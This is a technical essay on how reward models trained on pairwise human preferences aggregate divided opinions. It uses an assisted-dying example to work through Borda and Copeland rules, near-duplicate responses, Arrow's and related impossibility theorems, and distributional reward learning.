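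That proof assumes raters always choose what they value more. Raters who sometimes choose the other response reveal something about the strength of their preferences, but not enough to determine the average reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two responses and two Bradley–Terry raters, any method's estimate of the average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. If P beats Q 60% of the time, both raters might prefer P by 0.41 points. Or one might prefer P by 10 points and almost always pick it, while the other prefers Q by 1.39 points and picks P 20% of the time. P's average lead is 0.41 in the first case and 4.3 in the second. Raising the 10 to 100 would increase the average lead to about 49 but barely change the win rate, because the first rater already picks P almost every time.

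Siththaranjan and colleagues write a rater's utility for a response as the average utility plus a deviation. If the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, such as a normal curve, the fitted reward does rank responses by average utility. Of two responses, the one with the higher average then beats any third response at least as often as the other does, and wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so its Borda score is higher.

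Random errors of judgement may well be alike across responses and independent of each other, but the deviations of opposed camps are neither. In the assisted-dying example, members of camp 1 value A 0.4 above its average and B 0.4 below, members of camp 2 value A 0.6 below and B 0.6 above, and nobody deviates on C. A developer who treats moral disagreement as noise is therefore relying on a guarantee that fails when raters form opposed camps, which is when it would be needed.

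Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula showing that Borda scores measure percentiles instead of utility. A response's score is its percentile among all the responses in each rater's ranking, averaged over raters. Raising C's value from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves it in the middle of everyone's list, so its score doesn't change. If a rater's values roughly follow a bell curve, percentiles hardly change at the extremes, so very strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

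Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Students who need the grant lose out, but as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility also requires a common scale for comparing one camp's outrage with another's, and the camps may not agree on one for moral questions.

### Compromises and polarising answers

Several authors say that Borda's rule favours compromise. Halpern and colleagues write that it selects an answer that no subgroup strongly objects to over one backed by a narrower majority, and that it ranks polarising answers lower. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this tendency to models that feel like "the safe average". If so, this quality could result from the form of the loss as well as from deliberate safety training.

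*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across the five rankings, red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two. Red comes first because nobody ranks it last, even though a majority prefers blue to either alternative.

In the assisted-dying example, by contrast, A wins even though 40% of raters rank it last and nobody ranks C last. When two camps have exactly reversed rankings, the middle answer always scores 50%, because one camp prefers it to A and the other prefers it to B. A's score equals camp 1's share of raters, so a 51% majority would be enough to put the polarising answer first.

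Which response scores highest depends on which other responses raters see. Suppose they also compare another compromise, which everyone ranks just below C. C now wins 40% against A, 60% against B and 100% against the new response, an average of 67%. A still scores 60%, so C moves into first place, although no rater has changed their mind about A, B or C. Red benefits from green in the same way, since all five people prefer red to green.

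The same thing happens in version two of the example, where it would put first a response that neither camp likes.

### What majority labels change

Many developers collect several judgements on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Every win rate above one half then becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. The proof still holds, but a response's total is now the number of majority contests it wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns Borda's rule into Copeland's, which ranks options by their number of majority wins.

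In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue replaces red at the top. On the assisted-dying prompt, A wins two contests, C one and B none. The order is the same as before, and the weaker compromise could no longer lift C above A. But the labels would be the same whether camp 1 contained 51% of raters or all of them. Because every label for a given pair favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow, and only a penalty or stopping training early keeps the rewards from growing without limit. A question that divides the raters can therefore produce reward gaps as large as those for a question on which they all agree.

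Applying Copeland's rule exactly requires knowing which response in each pair a majority of the whole population prefers, but developers usually ask only a handful of raters. If a response has a true win rate of 60%, a majority of a random panel of three will prefer it 65% of the time, and a majority of a panel of five 68% of the time. Averaged over many panels, red would still narrowly win the colour example with three raters per pair, but blue would win with five. Panel size can therefore decide whether the compromise or the majority's favourite comes first, even though it looks like a matter of data quality.

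Designers can also choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) observes that the loss function implicitly determines the rule, and designs smooth losses meant to approach Copeland's rule or Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. Its experiments use synthetic preferences, so they can test which rule a loss implements but not which rule people would want.

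### Near-duplicate responses

Raters usually compare responses from a language model, which tends to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the assisted-dying list contains four versions of the firm "no" that raters cannot tell apart. C now wins 60% of its comparisons with each of four rivals and 40% with the other, so its Borda score rises from 50% to 56%. The fitted gap between A and C falls from 0.27 to about 0.14, although no rater's opinion of either has changed. Duplicates can also change the winner. If the colour list contained four indistinguishable shades of blue, blue would average 54% and overtake red, at 52%.

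Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any score. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses closer to it than to any other response on the list. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses compared.

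In a simple illustration, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners. The middle response gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. When a near-copy of one of these two is added, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, while the remaining responses get 0.34 and 0.24. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The paper proves that the weighted method is robust to near-copies as long as raters' values change smoothly across the space.

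The researchers also tried both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers and played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, answers about romance received the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates put art first. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the duplicates. The researchers designed this case to demonstrate the problem, and they say it does not show how often near-duplicates matter in practice. Their proofs also assume that every pair is compared many times, while in real datasets a response often appears only once.

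Halpern and colleagues add that the remedy replaces one difficulty with another, because someone has to specify when two responses count as close. That could be a serious problem for moral questions. A firm yes and a firm no to assisted dying may share nearly all their words. If the chosen measure placed them close together, the weights would treat opposed camps' answers as copies of one answer.

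### Rewards that cannot vary freely

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can be given its own score independently. A real reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, and changing one response's score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's fixed features. They proved that the fitted reward can violate unanimity, meaning that it can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

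The construction has three responses on which a majority and a minority hold opposite views, plus a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers one of the near-copies to its original. But the two groups disagree about all the large differences in features, and the weights that best fit those disagreements happen to rank that copy below its original. The result depends on the small difference between the two responses, so neither has to be a copy of the other. It holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses.

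Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose the two features are detail and clarity, and the rater cares twice as much about clarity. The first response scores 1 for detail and 0 for clarity, the second scores 0 for both, and the third scores −0.01 for detail and 0.01 for clarity, so the rater prefers the third to the second. Suppose also that the vector of the two weights must have length one. The first response has about one unit more detail than the others, so ranking it above them by a wide margin reduces the loss far more than anything else. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to detail, which puts the third response below the second.

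Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. When raters disagree, this limit arises without anyone imposing it, because large weights on a disputed feature produce large losses on the comparisons that go the other way. Common comparisons and those with big differences in features have the most influence on how the fit divides weight among features.

Halpern and colleagues defend the theorem's relevance on the grounds that unanimity is the strongest signal a group can give and that every standard voting rule follows it, although complete agreement among many raters is rare and the theorem may therefore seem remote from practice. The same mechanism could matter when raters disagree morally. People on both sides of the assisted-dying debate presumably prefer an answer that gets the law right to one that gets it slightly wrong. If their dispute over legalisation accounts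 for most of the variation in the data, a restricted reward could score accuracy wrongly even though both sides agree on it.

Training on majority labels does not prevent this failure. Ge and colleagues show that such training reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can, but that any linear rule using only which response the majority prefers in each pair will sometimes violate unanimity. They propose a modified form of Copeland's rule, which requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top, choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could rank next. The rule satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, and is efficient to compute. However, applying it requires knowing where raters are unanimous, and it replaces the loss used in ordinary training.

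Hollender and Kraiczy show that keeping the loss and using more flexible rewards is not enough to fix the problem. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. The proofs first fix the type of reward and then construct a set of responses for which unanimity fails, using more responses for more flexible rewards, so they do not show that a large reward model would fail on an ordinary dataset.

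Changing which responses are compared is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. No subject of dispute can then dominate the fit just because it appears more often or involves larger differences. Majority consistency can still fail, and real responses are much less evenly spread, but developers have some control over which pairs they show to raters. Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest that unanimity is a more realistic requirement when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they are a large group of people.

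### Richer features and the limits of one score

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that replacing restricted features with richer ones can make a reward model worse. They prove that the model's excess loss, which is how far it falls short of predicting the true win rates perfectly, splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining win rates onto one scale.

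Dong and colleagues give a small example of a Condorcet cycle, in which response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. If the features cannot distinguish two of the responses, the reward model has to predict a 50% win rate between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model still cannot fit the cycle, because the score differences around it must add up to zero. As features become richer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost tends to rise. Dong and colleagues report the same pattern in three datasets (ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers), where the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

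The assisted-dying example contains no cycle, but it still has a small agreement cost, about 0.002 per comparison, because no scores can reproduce three win rates of 60%. With features that did not distinguish A from B, the best reward would give all three responses the same score, and the excess loss would be about 0.020, all of it embedding loss. The richer features are clearly better here. They never make the best possible fit worse if the model can compute any score from them, because it can ignore the extra detail. In the cyclic example, the best reward gives all three responses equal scores with either set of features, so the total loss is the same and only the split between agreement cost and embedding loss changes. The intermediate optimum in the experiments must therefore have another source, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

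## What Arrow's theorem and related results rule out

Borda's rule ignores how strongly raters feel, and adding near-copies of a response can change which one wins. Developers could try another rule, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into one collective ranking breaks at least one of a few modest conditions. His theorem doesn't support the broader conclusion, drawn by some authors, that developers cannot align a model with a divided public. A less famous theorem about directions on a circle is more relevant to the problem of two opposed camps.

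### Arrow's conditions and why they conflict

Suppose that a finite group of two or more raters each rank the same responses to a prompt, and a rule turns their rankings into a collective result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out Arrow's conditions. Applied to model responses, they are:

- The rule gives a result whatever rankings the raters hold (unrestricted domain).
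- The result is a complete and transitive ranking. It compares every two responses, possibly as ties, and if it puts A above C and C above B, it puts A above B. Any reward model produces such a ranking, because it gives each response a number.
- If every rater prefers one response to another, so does the collective ranking (unanimity).
- The collective order of two responses depends only on how each rater orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). What raters think of a compromise cannot affect whether the firm yes ranks above the firm no.
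- No rater is a dictator, meaning someone whose every preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more responses. With only two, a majority vote among an odd number of raters satisfies them all. Independence is the least obvious condition, but it has some appeal in model training, where the list of responses depends partly on what the model happened to generate.

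The proof shows that if the other four conditions hold, one person has all the power. A group of raters is decisive if the collective ranking follows the group on every pair of responses its members agree on.

First, suppose a group gets A ranked above B when everyone else prefers B to A. Let its members rank the responses in the order A, B, C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The combined ranking then puts A above B by assumption, B above C by unanimity, and therefore A above C by transitivity. This holds however the outsiders order A and C, and by independence the combined order of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two. So the group gets A above C whenever all its members prefer A to C. Repeating the argument with other responses covers every pair, which makes the group decisive.

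The next step splits a decisive group into two parts. The first part ranks the responses A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts B above A, it agrees with the second part against everyone else, so the second part is decisive. If it doesn't, then A is at least level with B and so above C, which only the first part prefers, so the first part is decisive. Unanimity makes the group of all raters decisive, and repeating the split leaves smaller and smaller decisive groups until only one rater remains.

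### What Borda's rule gives up

Borda's rule satisfies every condition except independence. In the assisted-dying example, camp 1 (60% of raters) ranks the responses A, C, B and camp 2 ranks them B, C, A, so A (the firm yes) has a Borda score of 0.6 and C (the compromise) has 0.5. If camp 2 instead ranks them C, B, A, every rater still orders A and C as before. But every rater now prefers C to B, which raises C's score to 0.7, above A's unchanged 0.6.

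Whether this is a fault is debatable. Camp 2 now ranks another response between C and A, and one could take that as weak evidence that the camp cares more about the difference between C and A. A rule that satisfies independence must ignore such evidence.

According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson from decades of work on Arrow's theorem is that rules based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. That leaves many rules, which can each pick a different winner from the same votes. In an example from the paper, 23 voters rank three options: four choose A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Borda's rule puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time,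 drops the narrowest majority result and puts B first.

### Majority cycles

Ranked pairs has to drop a result because the majorities in that example contradict one another. Three raters are enough to produce such a contradiction. Suppose the first ranks the assisted-dying responses A, C, B, the second C, B, A, and the third B, A, C. The third rater might oppose legalisation but dislike an evasive answer even more than a firm yes. Then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two to one, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

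No scalar reward can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than C, C higher than B, and B higher than A. A reward can't match the win rates either. As Dong and colleagues explained, score differences around a cycle add up to zero, but three win rates of two thirds would require them to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no comparison is tied, a reward that orders every pair as the majority does exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Standard training may still fail to find such a reward. The earlier colour example had no cycle, yet the fitted reward put red above blue even though a majority preferred blue.

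Liu and colleagues also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three or more raters,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of raters, but in the theorem the number of raters stays fixed. One version assumes "impartial culture", which means that each rater independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The other lets some responses be more popular. Each has a positive weight, and a rater fills the places from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between fixed bounds, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest as the list grows.

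Under impartial culture, three raters produce a cycle among three given responses with probability 1/18. A list of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate triples, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. The theorem therefore guarantees a cycle somewhere on a long list, but that cycle could consist of three mediocre answers that nobody would want a model to give.

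The assumptions also leave out camps, which are groups of people who share a fixed ranking. Two camps never produce a cycle, however many responses they judge, because the larger camp wins every comparison. A cycle needs at least three different rankings. For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of mixtures of the six possible rankings produce a cycle, and *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure as one in sixteen. Both figures depend on treating every mixture as equally likely, which is a convenient baseline and not a finding about people.

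Real votes contain fewer cycles than these models suggest. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in direct comparison, in all but 2 of 538 US elections, 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish elections and 73.6% of 22,309 internet polls. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also treats sports results and other rankings as elections, the share is 86% overall but only 37% for rankings of cities. Another 28% of the city rankings have a city that ties with a rival but loses to none. In the remaining 35%, every city loses to some other, which requires a cycle. Options further down the list can form a cycle even when one option beats them all, so the shares with a winner don't measure how many elections are free of cycles.

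Cycles seem to be more common when the "voters" are criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. The search covered every combination of three measures and three models, so it had many chances to find a cycle. Still, cycles could also arise if developers rank responses by a vote among principles such as honesty and kindness.

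None of these figures comes from moral judgements of model responses. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that close contests make cycles more likely under impartial culture. Many moral questions divide people nearly evenly, but if each of two camps shares a single ranking, even a 51% majority produces no cycle. Cycles are therefore a poor explanation of what goes wrong in the assisted-dying example, where the majority ranking is consistent because it is camp 1's ranking.

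### Raters who misreport

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns voting rules that pick a single winner from rankings. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, every such rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by reporting a false ranking.

The softening of camp 2 in the Borda example could be such a lie. Its members really rank the responses B, C, A, and if everyone is honest, A wins, which is their worst result. If slightly more than half of them claim to prefer C to B, C wins instead. Camp 1 can respond by pretending to rank C, the compromise, last. If everyone in both camps misreports this way, A wins again with 0.6, B scores 0.5 and C only 0.4. A developer looking at these data would conclude that most people reject the compromise, although C is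 everyone's true second choice.

How much this matters depends on who gives the feedback. A contractor who judges a few hundred pairs has little influence on the model, little reason to care about the result and no knowledge of what others answered. Conitzer and colleagues note that not knowing others' answers may reduce the incentive to misreport, but that designers often can't count on it. An organised group of users giving feedback on a political topic is a more plausible threat.

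Averaging numerical ratings gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but a false rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the rater's true opinion. Taking the median removes this incentive, because the median is 6 either way. But when raters are split into camps, the median discards the minority's view. If 60% of raters give a response 9 and 40% give it 1, the average is 5.8, but the median is 9 and would stay there whatever ratings the minority gave.

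Rules that choose at random can also discourage lying, and in 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that output a lottery over the options. With three or more options and no limit on voters' preferences, the only rules that never reward lying and always choose an option if everyone ranks it first are random dictatorships. Such a rule draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite. If every rater is equally likely to be drawn, the rule gives the firm yes 60% of the time, the firm no 40% of the time, and the compromise never. In version one of the example, where everyone values the compromise at 0.8, the lottery's average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

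Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply this idea to model training. In their setting, a model repeatedly chooses between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. The model's "impact" is a list of numbers that records how far its choices shift each feature, on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The possible impacts form a convex set, so any average of possible impacts is also possible. One fixed model can therefore match a random dictatorship's effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as one likes, without anyone drawing lots. The match holds for totals over all queries, so the model's answers to a particular question may still occur in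 different proportions than under the random dictatorship.

Because such preferences are less varied than those in Gibbard's theorem, other rules also give people no reason to misreport their preferences, including a separate majority vote on each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a small group cares greatly about something that a large majority mildly opposes, as with the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, runaway vehicles and chatbot responses, did not show that pattern, and the loss in them was limited. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who rated chatbot responses did worse than they would have if the model had chosen at random. All the results require a fixed set of features that captures what people care about, which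 is a strong assumption for moral disagreement.

The paper also proves that ordinary reward learning has the same total effect on welfare as random dictatorship, which picks a random rater for each query and follows that rater's choice. The proof assumes that queries in deployment match those in training, and that the model chooses between options with exactly the probabilities its reward implies. Policy training usually pushes a model further towards high-reward options than those probabilities would, so deployed models need not behave like random dictatorships.

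### Two opposed directions

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every combination of rankings, and a population with two camps is one of the easy cases. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved a theorem in 1980 that applies more directly to opposed views. Suppose a model's answers about assisted dying can vary in how much weight they give to personal choice and how much they give to protecting vulnerable people. These two weights define a plane, and each rater wants the answers to move in some direction on it. If we ignore how strong the preferences are, each one is a point on a circle.

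The natural way to combine two directions is to take the one halfway between them, so raters at 0° and 90° get 45°. If the second rater moves to 179°, the result is 89.5°. At 181°, the shorter arc between the raters is on the other side of the circle, and the result jumps to 270.5°. Moving one rater by two degrees has almost reversed the collective direction. At exactly 180°, there are two equally good midpoints and no reason to choose either.

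*Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) states Chichilnisky's theorem that no rule for combining opinions represented as points on a circle, or on a sphere of any dimension, is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. A continuous rule's result changes only slightly when opinions change slightly. An anonymous rule gives the same result regardless of who holds which opinion, and a unanimous rule returns the direction all raters want if they agree on one.

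Suppose two raters each hold an opinion that is a point on a circle. If one opinion stays fixed while the other moves once around the circle, the result must return to where it started, so it goes around some whole number of times, $k$. By anonymity, moving the other rater's opinion instead also takes the result around $k$ times. Moving one and then the other therefore takes it around $2k$ times, and by continuity, so does moving both together. But when both raters agree throughout, unanimity makes the result follow them around exactly once. So $2k=1$, which no whole number satisfies.

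Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, shows that the rankings of three options, except complete indifference, also form a circle. The six strict rankings are arcs, and the rankings with one tie are the points where two arcs meet. Fang proves that no anonymous and unanimous rule on the full circle satisfies a condition similar to continuity. The condition is that when raters turn some strict preferences into ties, the collective ranking can change only by turning strict preferences into ties.

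On this circle, the two camps in the assisted-dying example, with rankings A, C, B and B, C, A, lie exactly opposite each other. One route between them passes through rankings that put the compromise, C, first. Its midpoint is C above a tie between A and B, which suits the version of the example in which both camps like the compromise. The other route passes through rankings that put C last. Its midpoint is a tie between A and B above C, which suits the version in which both camps dislike the compromise. Since the two versions produce the same rankings, a rule that uses only rankings has no basis for choosing between the midpoints.

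The theorem does not apply if the rule may also report no direction, an exception that reward models use. This adds the circle's centre to the possible outputs, and plain averaging then satisfies all three conditions. Two equal camps with opposite preferences average to zero, but the average is uninformative near that point. If 51% of raters point one way and 49% the other, the average has length 0.02, and a system that follows its direction regardless of length will reverse when two raters in a hundred change sides. Keeping the whole distribution of directions avoids this problem, because distributions can be averaged continuously without opposite preferences cancelling, so the result still contains both modes.

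### Does this make alignment by voting impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating all raters equally. The paper's stronger claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] is impossible", relies on a 1970 theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen showed that no rule can accept all rankings, respect unanimity, and also give at least two people each the final say over some pair of options that concerns only that person. Mishra infers that a democratically trained model will always violate someone's private ethical preferences, and recommends aligning models narrowly with particular groups.

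The example in the paper doesn't produce the contradiction. Two raters judge three statements about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not (2), or its agenda is too complicated to classify (3). The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. If the first has the final say between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3, the model should choose statement 2. This respects both raters' rights, and they don't both prefer any other statement to 2, because the second ranks it first. To produce the contradiction, the second rater would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, but their rights would put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1.

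Sen's theorem is sound despite this slip, but it proves only that certain rights can conflict with unanimity for some combinations of preferences. Mishra needs them to conflict in every population. The inference from Arrow has a similar gap, since Borda's rule and many others treat all raters equally but violate independence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes more generally that classical guarantees are typically about the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed.

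Conitzer and colleagues, who mention Mishra's use of Arrow, see the theorem as a reason to choose the voting rule deliberately. For instance, they propose having a jury rank each set of responses, then combining the rankings with a stated voting rule before fitting a reward. They don't settle which rule to use, which remains a question of values. Mishra's more modest recommendation that developers publish the rule they use fits this view well and doesn't require an impossibility theorem.

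### Ways around the theorems

One way around Arrow's theorem is to collect numerical utilities that allow strength of preference to be compared between people. Without a common scale, the impossibility remains even with numerical utilities, as Sen also showed. Multiplying all of one camp's values by ten then changes nothing about that camp's preferences, so a rule must not respond to it. If utilities can be compared, John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem suggests a form for the rule. If individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

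The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In version one of the assisted-dying example, the compromise has the highest weighted sum as long as a member of camp 2 counts for between 0.375 and 6 times as much as a member of camp 1, so a rough comparison is enough. In version two, the best response changes from the firm yes to the firm no once that ratio exceeds 1.5. Nobody can measure moral conviction across camps that precisely, and each camp has a reason to overstate its own conviction.

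Another possibility is that people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from that person's favourite in either direction. With an odd number of people, majority voting then produces no cycles, and the median person's favourite beats every other option. Choosing that favourite gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

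In the assisted-dying example, the answers can be placed on a line, with the compromise between the firm yes and the firm no. Preferences are single-peaked on this line if no rater ranks the compromise last. In the three-rater cycle, the rater who disliked evasive answers breaks this pattern by ranking the compromise last. Fang shows that single-peaked preferences don't form a closed circle and that, for three options, a rule with all three desired properties exists. The circle doesn't close because the restriction removes the rankings in which the compromise comes last.

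But avoiding cycles does little to help the minority. The median rater belongs to camp 1, so majority voting chooses the firm yes, even when both camps would be nearly as happy with the compromise as with their first choice. Moral views may also vary along several dimensions, and then no single line will fit them.

Lotteries let both camps' answers occur, and they can also resolve a cycle. In the three-rater example, giving each response a third of the time is a maximal lottery, meaning no other mixture of responses beats it on average. Conitzer and colleagues add that a model's output is random anyway, so the options to choose among could be probability distributions over responses.

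The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to stop requiring one complete ranking. Leaving some pairs unranked helps little, since a rule that ranks one response above another only when everyone agrees would give every rater a veto and leave all three assisted-dying responses unranked. Choosing only a winner doesn't help either, because a similar impossibility theorem covers those rules. A system could instead keep a separate ranking for each camp, or give different people different answers. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine many rankings into one, so it doesn't apply to such a system as long as each person cares only about the answers they receive.

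On moral questions, people often care what answers the model gives to others. An opponent of assisted dying may object more to the model giving patients a permissive answer than to receiving one themselves. The options to be ranked are then assignments of answers to all users, and if the developer wants one collective ranking of those assignments, Arrow's conditions conflict again.

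## Representing disagreement as score distributions or as several reward functions

Instead of a single score, a reward model can give each response a probability distribution over scores. Developers can also fit several reward functions, each representing one coherent viewpoint. Using a distribution is a smaller change to ordinary training and can show which responses raters disagree about, but developers need several reward functions to show which opinions go together in the same person.

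### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary scores follow average win rates, also proposed distributional preference learning, in which a model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response. The distribution should describe how the response's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging. It does not measure uncertainty from limited data, so even unlimited data would not reduce it to a single score.

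The method has two forms. In the mean-and-variance form, the model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for each response, and the score follows a normal distribution with these values. To predict a comparison, imagine drawing one score for each response independently. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

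where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss for a comparison is $-\log P$ of the choice that the rater made. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted win rate is 92%. If both are 2, it falls to 64%. A close contest can therefore mean that two responses have similar averages, or that their averages differ but opinions vary widely.

In the categorical form, developers fix a row of evenly spaced scores $u_1<\dots<u_n$, and the model gives each response a probability $q(u_i\mid y)$ for each of them. The predicted win rate adds up all the pairs of scores in which the first response comes out ahead, counting ties as half:

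$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q(u_i\mid y_1)\,q(u_j\mid y_2)\,t_{ij},\qquad t_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & u_i>u_j\\ \tfrac12 & u_i=u_j\\ 0 & u_i<u_j.\end{cases}$$

The loss is again $-\log P$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the amount of hidden context in a dataset with a measure borrowed from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the mean scores across responses}}{\text{variance of the mean scores}+\text{average variance within a response's distribution}}.$$

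If every response had one agreed score, $r^2$ would be 1. The more the scores of a single response vary, the lower it gets.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data in which they knew how people valued each option. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at $a$, while half the population valued the options above 0.8 at $2a$ and the other half valued them at 0. The fitted distributions were wide only above 0.8, where the two halves disagreed.

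They then used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained models on each half and on both together, without labels showing which instruction the rater had followed. In the mean-and-variance form, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. In the categorical form, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

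Mixing two instructions lowers $r^2$ in both forms, but a single value means little by itself. The categorical form gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value the mean-and-variance form gave for the mixture. A low $r^2$ also does not show that raters fall into camps, because partly random choices spread the scores too.

The distributions can also change which response a model prefers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one. They recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher and, for ordinary prompts, how often it agreed with raters about which response was more helpful.

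| Model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
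| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. A response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other has a low 1st percentile even if its average is good. The improvement comes entirely from this rule. With ranking by the mean, both distributional models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did.

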